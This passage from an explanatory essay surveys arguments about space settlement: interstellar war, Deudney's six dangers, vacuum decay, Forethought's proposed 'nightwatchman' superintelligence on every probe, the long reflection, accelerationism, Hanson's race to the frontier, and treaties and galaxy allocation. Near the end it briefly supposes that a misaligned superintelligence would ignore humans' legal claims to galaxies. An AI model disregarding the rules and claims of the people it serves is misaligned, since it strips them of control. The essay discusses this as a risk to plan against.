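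This matters partly because their missiles could arrive with little warning. At 99 percent of light speed, a missile would take 202 years to travel 200 light years, so it would hit two years after the defenders saw the launch. The defenders' latest news of the attackers' intentions would be 200 years old. But two years is long enough to launch a counterattack, and the attacker could not be sure of killing everyone in a colony spread over many habitats. So deterrence might still work, provided the defenders could tell who had attacked them.

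These arguments show that interstellar war is possible, not that it is likely. Even Torres concluded in Nautilus only that the risk of human annihilation "could actually rise" in a colonized universe. The paper argues for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so the possibility of war may be enough for Torres. But staying home could also end terribly. Ćirković points out that if spacefaring species are as warlike as Torres fears, aliens could easily wipe out humans who had never left Earth.

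Ćirković also warns that natural disasters will eventually destroy a civilization that stays on Earth. That is a reason to leave someday, but not soon. By the asteroid estimate he uses, the chance of extinction from an impact in the next thousand years is only about one in 100,000.

### Deudney's *Dark Skies*

Torres worries most about wars between distant civilizations, while the political scientist Daniel Deudney expects trouble within the solar system. His book *Dark Skies* (2020) draws on geopolitics, which explains how states behave partly by their location, their distance from each other and their weapons. He argues that independent colonies would be hard for Earth to control but close enough to attack it from above. He thinks space technology has already made the world more dangerous, because nuclear missiles travel through space. Globus objects that this is like blaming carmakers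 for tank warfare.

Deudney lists six dangers, and his critics have a reply to each.

| Danger | Deudney's concern | A reply |
|---|---|---|
| War | Colonies fight Earth and each other | Globus: plentiful resources remove one motive, and fragile habitats make settlers cautious |
| Asteroid attack | Technology that deflects asteroids can also aim them at Earth | Globus: nuclear weapons are easier to aim and hide |
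| Weaker restraints | Rivalry with colonies undermines limits on nuclear weapons, AI and other technology | Gottlieb: AI will probably arrive before colonies or alongside them |
| Tyranny | Threats from space push a world government toward totalitarianism | Globus: North and South Korea faced similar conditions, and only one is totalitarian |
| New species | Altered humans replace or kill the rest | Gottlieb: people will alter themselves on Earth anyway |
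| Unknown dangers | Settlers develop technology with unforeseen effects | Globus: a disaster big enough to end life on Earth might spare other settlements |

Globus objects that Deudney neither quantifies these dangers nor compares them with those of a future without settlements. Globus thinks the comparison obviously favors settlement, because independent colonies could survive a nuclear war on Earth and repopulate the planet. But he also says we cannot know whether settlement would make war more or less likely, so the comparison is less obvious than he claims.

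Several of Deudney's arguments involve asteroids, which Globus calls poor weapons. Hitting Earth with one takes precise aim, often years in advance, while a small push can make it miss, and astronomers would probably notice in time. Gottlieb adds that missions from bases around the solar system could reach dangerous asteroids faster.

Even so, natural impacts of this size are so rare that deliberate ones could be unlikely and still be the greater danger. Suppose deflection technology removed the natural risk of one in a million per century but created a one-in-100,000 risk per century of a deliberate strike. The total risk would be ten times higher. Milligan thinks the danger might be temporary, since people could use the same technology to push a weaponized asteroid off course.

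Deudney also claims that colonies would make AI more dangerous. Even if governments on Earth agreed to restrict superintelligence, colonies might develop it out of their reach, and competition with the colonies could tempt those governments to drop their limits. Gottlieb finds this odd because colonists would know that a superintelligence could threaten them wherever they lived, but AI companies on Earth face the same danger and are trying to build it anyway. He argues more convincingly that if superintelligence comes before large colonies exist, the colonies cannot affect whether someone builds it. Deudney's worry would become more serious if governments managed to hold AI back for a century or more.

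Deudney supports satellites that monitor the climate and check whether countries are keeping arms agreements, along with some scientific missions. But he thinks no single government or company should be able to redirect asteroids, and he wants humanity to put off colonizing Mars and the asteroids for at least several centuries.

Milligan doubts this is realistic. He wishes countries had given up nuclear weapons, but they did not, and he sees no political route to giving up space colonies either. He also thinks Deudney's program would hold back planetary science. Research on Venus, for example, helped scientists recognize the greenhouse effect on Earth. That research did not need colonies, but Milligan argues that more ambitious science would need more infrastructure in space. He expects expansion to be beneficial overall, though it would bring familiar kinds of problems and lead to neither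 utopia nor dystopia. Gottlieb would also settle space, but says he is not especially confident about it.

### Ten million chances of disaster

Even if almost all settlers were careful, there might be so many of them that someone would cause a disaster. Suppose humans settle 10 million star systems, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys them all. The chance that at least one does so is

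1 − (1 − 10^-6)^(10^7) ≈ 1 − e^-10 ≈ 99.995%

To get this down to 1 percent, each system's chance would have to be about one in a billion.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that some star system will inevitably go wrong. It credits Jordan Stone with the "vulnerable universe hypothesis," the idea that a single reckless or murderous civilization could destroy every other civilization within reach.

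The calculation holds only if the risks in different systems are independent. The laws of physics are the same in every system, and if they rule out such a catastrophe, the chance is zero however many systems there are. Someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that physics allows it, and accepts the other numbers, should put the total risk at just under 1 percent. Shared technology can also link the risks. If all 10 million systems relied on the same safety technology, and the only danger was a one-in-a-million chance of a design flaw, the total risk would be one in a million. But Forethought expects colonies to drift apart culturally, which would make their risks more independent over time.

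The best-known candidate for such a catastrophe is false vacuum decay. Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. If something pushed a small region into a lower state, the change would spread outward at about the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Torres writes that the universe appears to be in a "metastable" state, which would make this possible. Ćirković calls that claim irresponsible because physicists do not yet have the theory they would need to determine whether it is true.

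Even if space is metastable, it might be impossible for any technology to trigger the decay. If some technology could, staying on Earth would not make humans safe, because aliens or someone in a laboratory on Earth might trigger it.

The same calculation is less alarming when applied to suffering, because suffering in one system does not automatically spread to the others. With the same numbers, about 10 systems out of 10 million would go wrong, which could still be an s-risk.

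### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a few basic rules. It calls this AI a "nightwatchman," after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that protects people and property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. The idea came from a supplement on space governance by the AI Futures Project.

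The nightwatchman would make sure it always remained more powerful than anyone else in its colony. To do this, it might have to monitor heavy industry and any attempt to build another superintelligence. No probe could leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman on board, so the system would spread as far as the settlers did.

This accepts Torres's claim that no distant government could keep the peace. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbors might not find out for millions of years, and they might then strengthen their own defenses rather than punish the attacker. A nightwatchman would already be there and could stop an attack before it started. Colonies would also have less reason to strike first if they knew their neighbors had nightwatchmen too.

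Nightwatchmen would stop people from seizing other people's resources, wasting resources in a race to expand, endangering the universe or causing astronomical suffering. Otherwise the colonists could govern themselves as they liked. Nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for shared projects, such as defense against aliens.

Nightwatchmen could also enforce agreements. In Forethought's example, Earl, on Earth, agrees to create blissful minds for Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. Without a nightwatchman, Earl might keep his side of the bargain for two million years before learning that Andy had cheated. Nightwatchmen could enforce Tomasik's proposed deals about digital suffering in the same way.

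Forethought admits that the plan would be a form of lock-in. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, but dangerous people could get around rules that were too narrow or rewrite rules that were too easy to change. Forethought wants legitimate authorities to be able to update the rules, perhaps by a universal vote, but this would be slow because a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. A bad rule could stay in force long after everyone wanted it gone.

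Identical nightwatchmen could also share a bug. Using different designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. If each design has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, using a single design leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance that every colony has the flaw, while using 100 independent designs leaves a 9.5 percent chance that at least one is flawed. One may be enough for catastrophe if a rogue colony can destroy the universe. A single design would also undermine the insurance argument, because every settlement would depend on the same AI.

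The third drawback is surveillance. Nightwatchmen might have to monitor every large industrial site in every star system, which some people would see as incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought suggests the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every available star and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other. Most people who ever live might be born after that. But nothing would then prevent astronomical suffering within a galaxy.

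Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow rules. No one can give that guarantee today, and it would have to be in place before the first probe left, because a single fast probe without a nightwatchman could found colonies that no one would ever catch up with.

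## Whether expansion should wait, and who would control it

Forethought suggests holding probes back until people have thought through the nightwatchmen's rules. It may even be worth waiting until technology is nearly as advanced as it can get, because only then would people know which dangers to guard against. Toby Ord has a broader reason to wait.

### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord lays out three stages for humanity. The first is to reach "existential security," in which existential risk is low and stays low. The second is the long reflection, when a safe humanity works out what is worth doing. People would start doing it only in the third stage.

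Security has to come first because reflection takes time. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at Ord's one in six per century, the chance of getting through a thousand years of reflection would be

(1 − 1/6)^10 ≈ 16%

Ordinary life, including politics, science and trade, could continue in the meantime. Only irreversible choices would have to wait, and launching self-replicating probes is one of the clearest examples.

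Waiting would forfeit little of the reachable universe. Ord estimates that cosmic expansion puts about one part in five billion of it out of reach each year, so 10,000 years of reflection would lose about two millionths. Bostrom's argument for accepting delay to reduce risk would easily justify that loss.

Delaying expansion could lose us more space if aliens are expanding too. In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues proposed a model of "grabby aliens", civilizations that expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent new civilizations from arising there. This would explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history, since later there may be no room left. Hanson and his colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If the meeting is 200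 million years away, a delay of 10,000 years would lose us at most about 0.015 percent of the volume we could otherwise settle, while a delay of 10 million years could lose us up to 14 percent. So the model gives us little reason to hurry, though it is a reason not to reflect for millions of years.

Enforcing the wait is a bigger problem. Accelerating Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe to 1 percent of light speed takes only as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in about twelve and a half hours. At that speed the probe would take about 420 years to reach the nearest star, so the authorities would have about 410 years to send a faster one to get there first. A faster unauthorized probe would be much harder to stop after launch, but it would also need more energy, which might make the preparations easier to spot.

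An agreement to wait would also have to last far longer than arms control treaties do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

Hanson has called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea." He argues that many small choices add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a strong world government, and a government that strong could decide that the reflection should never end. A ban that covered only launches to other stars would take much less power to enforce, and people could still argue and experiment freely within the solar system.

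AI might also shorten the wait. If superintelligent advisers could do centuries of philosophy in a few years, the ban might only have to last decades. But this requires AIs that are good at moral philosophy, and an AI that can design a starship may not be.

### The case for speed

Effective accelerationists ("e/acc") do not want to wait. The movement's founding text is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who then wrote as "Beff Jezos," and a pseudonymous coauthor. They start from a theory in physics that matter tends to organize itself in ways that capture and use up more energy. They conclude that the universe favors larger and smarter civilizations, and that people should go along with this. They also expect that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars.

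Accelerationists often measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 in a paper on detecting aliens. A Type I civilization uses all the energy available on its planet, about 10^16 watts. Type II uses its star's whole output, about 4 × 10^26 watts, and Type III uses a galaxy's, roughly a hundred billion times more. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, so its energy use would have to grow 500-fold to reach Type I. Some people have made climbing the scale a goal. *Cryptotelemeritocracy for Space Exploitation* (2026), an online plan for a space enterprise, proposes that the enterprise build Dyson swarms around every star in the Galaxy and then keep expanding for as long as it can.

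The investor Marc Andreessen makes a more practical case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then increase it a thousandfold. He also argues that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI could have prevented.

The argument from physics is weak. Even if matter tends to use up energy, that doesn't make using up energy good, just as it doesn't make a forest fire good. The argument about lives is much stronger, but like Bostrom's 2026 calculation, it supports faster medical progress, not settling space. Astral Codex Ten adds that even a deliberately slow plan for AI could bring triple-digit economic growth in the 2030s and a cure for cancer by 2035, exceeding the accelerationists' own forecasts.

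Energy use is also a poor measure of success because it includes wasted energy. A civilization that used a star's entire output just to outrun its neighbors would score as high as one that used it to support trillions of good lives.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson described such a race in his 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. If nothing travels faster than light and nobody controls the frontier, the settlers who put the most into reaching new places will get there first. Their colonies inherit the habit and send out more "seeds". Settlers who stop to enjoy their gains fall behind, so after many generations only racers remain at the frontier, even if almost nobody started out wanting to race. Hanson uses this reasoning to predict how long settlers would stay at each stop, how many seeds they would launch, and how fast the seeds would fly.

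Near the speed of light, going slightly faster takes much more energy. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion brakes, a probe that travels at 90 percent of light speed rather than 80 has to be about 85 times heavier at launch, because it needs more fuel to stop, and launching it takes about 160 times as much energy. It crosses a million light-years in 1.11 million years instead of 1.25 million, and anyone racing to arrive first would gladly use the extra fuel and energy to get there 139,000 years earlier.

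It is less clear that this would use up much of a star's resources. Even 160 times Armstrong and Sandberg's six hours of sunlight is only about 40 days' worth, and the Sun will shine for billions of years. The waste would be serious if racers kept pushing closer to light speed, or found a way to use up a star quickly. Forethought says it is "pretty unclear" how feasible this would be, but worries that in the worst case a race could use up much of the future's value and spread "locust" values, held by settlers who want only to acquire and consume.

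Hanson's model also predicts that the wave would leave isolated inhabited systems among large quiet regions full of unused resources. Slower settlers could still use these resources if the racers let them. The more lasting damage might be to the frontier, where most territory would be held by the people who cared least about what to do with it.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A race to settle space could be decided within the solar system, long before anyone reached another star. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could take unclaimed resources in the solar system, then outgrow and dominate its rivals without ever attacking them. The solar system has the energy for such growth, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much as reaches Earth.

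A head start matters because growth would be exponential. An industry that captured as much sunlight as reaches Earth would need to double about 31 times to capture the Sun's whole output. If it doubled every month, a rival that started three years late might find nothing left to take. Jordan Stone, who proposed the vulnerable universe hypothesis, estimates that if one group invested $500 million to start a Dyson swarm, another that began four years later would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. He thinks the first group might pass itself off as an asteroid mining company, though he gives it only about a 20 percent chance of hiding its plans, and not for long.

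Being first would not guarantee control. Rivals with the same technology would probably not wait four years, and a latecomer could shade the first swarm by building its own collectors closer to the Sun, as long as the equipment could withstand the heat.

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, guessed in reply to Stone that Earth has so much room for growth that one group could gain a decisive advantage without going to space, though he stressed that he might be wrong. Humanity uses only about one 9,000th as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight, so there is room to grow. If growth also speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the largest economy will pull further ahead. Even without that effect, small differences in growth rates compound. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, America grows by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, which would leave America about nine times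 larger after a decade.

If Davidson is right, an agreement about space would come too late to prevent one group from dominating, and rules for AI and industry on Earth would matter more. Stone himself thinks the contest on Earth will determine about 70 percent of the long-term future, and the contest for the Sun about 30 percent.

### Who is ahead now

The United States has by far the strongest position in space. Forethought's November 2026 podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* discusses why SpaceX could give the country around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The US might then try to lock out its rivals, who could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground, or attacking launch sites. Parrack and Davidson also consider whether dominance in space could break nuclear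 deterrence. Parrack expects the US to build the capability but hold back from using it.

Getting there first would bring other advantages. Good orbits are scarce, and whoever launches more often gets more chances to learn from mistakes. Once robots can make things from material already in space, the leader no longer has to launch everything from Earth. The episode also raises the possibility that a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

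The first large industry in orbit may be computing. Elon Musk has said that within two or three years, space will be the cheapest place to put AI. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* is more cautious. A solar panel in the right orbit collects three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on Earth, but launching a kilogram costs about $1,500. If launch cost $250 a kilogram, solar power in space would cost the same as off-grid power on Earth, and at $50 it would be cheaper than every current source. Cooling is manageable. Chip failures are a bigger problem, because about 9 percent of chips would fail each year and nobody would go up to replace them.

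Forethought doubts that, without a dramatic advance in AI, orbit will hold a meaningful share of computing power before 2030, though it could take much or even most of the new capacity built in the 2030s. Advanced AI might speed this up, or delay it if companies in a hurry to grow burned oil and gas on Earth first. SpaceX, which also runs a leading AI lab, owns the only rocket on track to make orbital computing affordable soon, so the first mover could be a company rather than a country.

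### What the law settles

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon, an asteroid or any other part of space as territory. *Star Wars*, a paper by the left-leaning British think tank Common Wealth, describes two disputes about this ban. One is whether it also applies to companies and individuals. The other is whether it covers mined materials as well as the land itself. Common Wealth says that until recently lawyers read the ban as covering all of these, since private property traditionally depends on a state to guarantee it.

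Since 2015, American law has let citizens own the resources they extract in space, on the view that extraction is not in itself a claim to territory. The Artemis Accords, nonbinding principles that the US introduced in 2020, take the same view. Dozens of countries have signed them, but China and Russia have not. The Accords also provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others should coordinate with that country to avoid interference. They do not settle how much one company may mine or who gets the best sites.

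Neither agreement clearly limits how much sunlight one owner may collect. A Dyson swarm would orbit the Sun without claiming any territory, so its owner could capture nearly all of the solar system's energy without obviously breaking the rule against appropriation. Other countries could argue that this ignored the treaty's duty to show due regard for their interests, but nobody has tested that argument on anything like this scale.

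Even the clear rules are hard to enforce. UNU-CRIS, a United Nations University institute, found in 2025 that the treaty lacks the enforcement mechanisms to deal with unregulated mining. A UN subcommittee is working on rules for space resources, but the peace group Project Ploughshares warned in 2024 that events could outpace the subcommittee.

In November 2026, President Trump issued a proclamation, *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (The White House, 2026). It asserts a right to develop and settle the solar system under American law, according to *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (Dinner, 2026). *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”* (Smith, 2026) notes that its ambitions extend beyond the solar system. A proclamation cannot rewrite a treaty, but the leading space power's actions can influence how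 others interpret an ambiguous one.

### Bans, triggers and expiry dates

Forethought suggests several ways to keep options open. Governments could ban the ownership or use of certain space resources, or require international approval first. Any new space law could include a clause that forbids travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, except for verified scientific missions. Forethought thinks the clause might meet little resistance because officials consider interstellar travel remote. But governments that accept the clause without taking it seriously may drop it as soon as it conflicts with their interests.

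Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes getting countries to agree that "seizers keepers" grabs are illegal under the existing treaty. If that treaty seems likely to collapse once space resources become valuable, people could design a replacement in advance.

Limits could also apply only later, once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. This makes them easier to accept now, because nobody has to give up anything yet. But the trigger needs a careful definition. The Space Foundation, an industry group, valued the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, already more than half a percent of world output, mostly because it counts services such as satellite navigation. A late trigger could also leave little time to act. If the space economy doubled every month, it would go from 1 percent of Earth's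 economy to exceeding it in under seven months.

Expiry clauses deal with the opposite danger, that a bad rule lasts forever. Forethought quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should lapse after 19 years. It suggests that a law might instead expire after a certain amount of computation, since digital minds could live through centuries of debate in one calendar year. But if the rules vanish when they expire, the strongest party can take what it likes, and if settlement stays forbidden until everyone agrees on new rules, any country can block it indefinitely.

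### Who gets the galaxies

The "Space Governance Plan" is a more detailed proposal for dividing space. It supplements the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, and lists the space plan under "speculative analysis." According to Astral Codex Ten, the main text leaves out this material because details such as how to auction galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington.

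The plan would give people claims to space resources that they could trade for assets on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period. The resources could be released in stages, with 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on. A tenth could also go to people who behaved altruistically. Universal rights, including protection from torture and slavery, would apply everywhere, though it might take a superintelligence to work out exactly what counts as torture for a digital mind.

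Dividing about 20 billion reachable galaxies equally among 8 billion people would give each person two and a half, but that equality might not last. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong post, objects that the rich would buy up other people's galaxies, and that whoever was wealthy when AGI arrived would stay ahead forever. It compares the plan to Russia's privatization in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. It also argues that inequality in galaxies would be worse than inequality in luxuries, because someone with a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as someone with one.

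The post proposes making the shares impossible to sell, or allocating only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and each further shell later. A ban on sales would protect people from bad bargains, but it would also stop them from trading a distant galaxy they will never see for something they want today. If later allocations give each person an equal share, people could copy themselves to get more. The post suggests counting copies as one person, which may work for exact duplicates but gets harder as the copies become more different.

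The plan also warns that if people expect shares to reflect bargaining power, they will spend the intelligence explosion before the division fighting for position instead of making AI safe. The post argues that tradable claims create the same incentive, since people could use wealth on Earth to buy galaxies. An early promise of equal shares that nobody could sell would do more to reduce this competition, if people believed it.

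### Would anyone obey?

*on owning galaxies* rejects the idea that property rights will survive superintelligence and that people will trade OpenAI shares for galaxies, and blames it on a "huge lack of imagination." Property rights depend on someone to enforce them. A misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to respect a legal claim to a galaxy, and no treaty about space would help against it.

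If the AI obeys its owners, any agreement about space depends on the owners keeping their word. A country can leave the Outer Space Treaty with one year's notice. A year seemed short in 1967, but an industry that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in that time.

Rules have a better chance if several powers survive the transition and none can safely defy the rest. These powers would need some agreement and could start from an existing one. They also have a reason to agree early, while nobody knows who will win. Forethought argues that 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of it. This is true for anyone whose needs could be met by a small part of the pie, but the two options are worth the same to someone who values each extra galaxy as much as the last, as Hanson's racers would.

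Superintelligence could also make agreements stronger by monitoring everyone and enforcing commitments indefinitely, so a rule written in haste might last far too long. *Space governance*, from 80,000 Hours, says early work could make an irreversible mistake less likely, but that it is much less clear how to make a real difference here than in some of 80,000 Hours' other top areas.

Forethought's model for a temporary agreement is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim rules, which helped persuade countries other than the US to join. They started negotiating permanent rules after five years, and those took effect four years later. If space industry grew as fast as some of these forecasts suggest, all of the Sun's energy could be taken well before a nine-year process like that ended.
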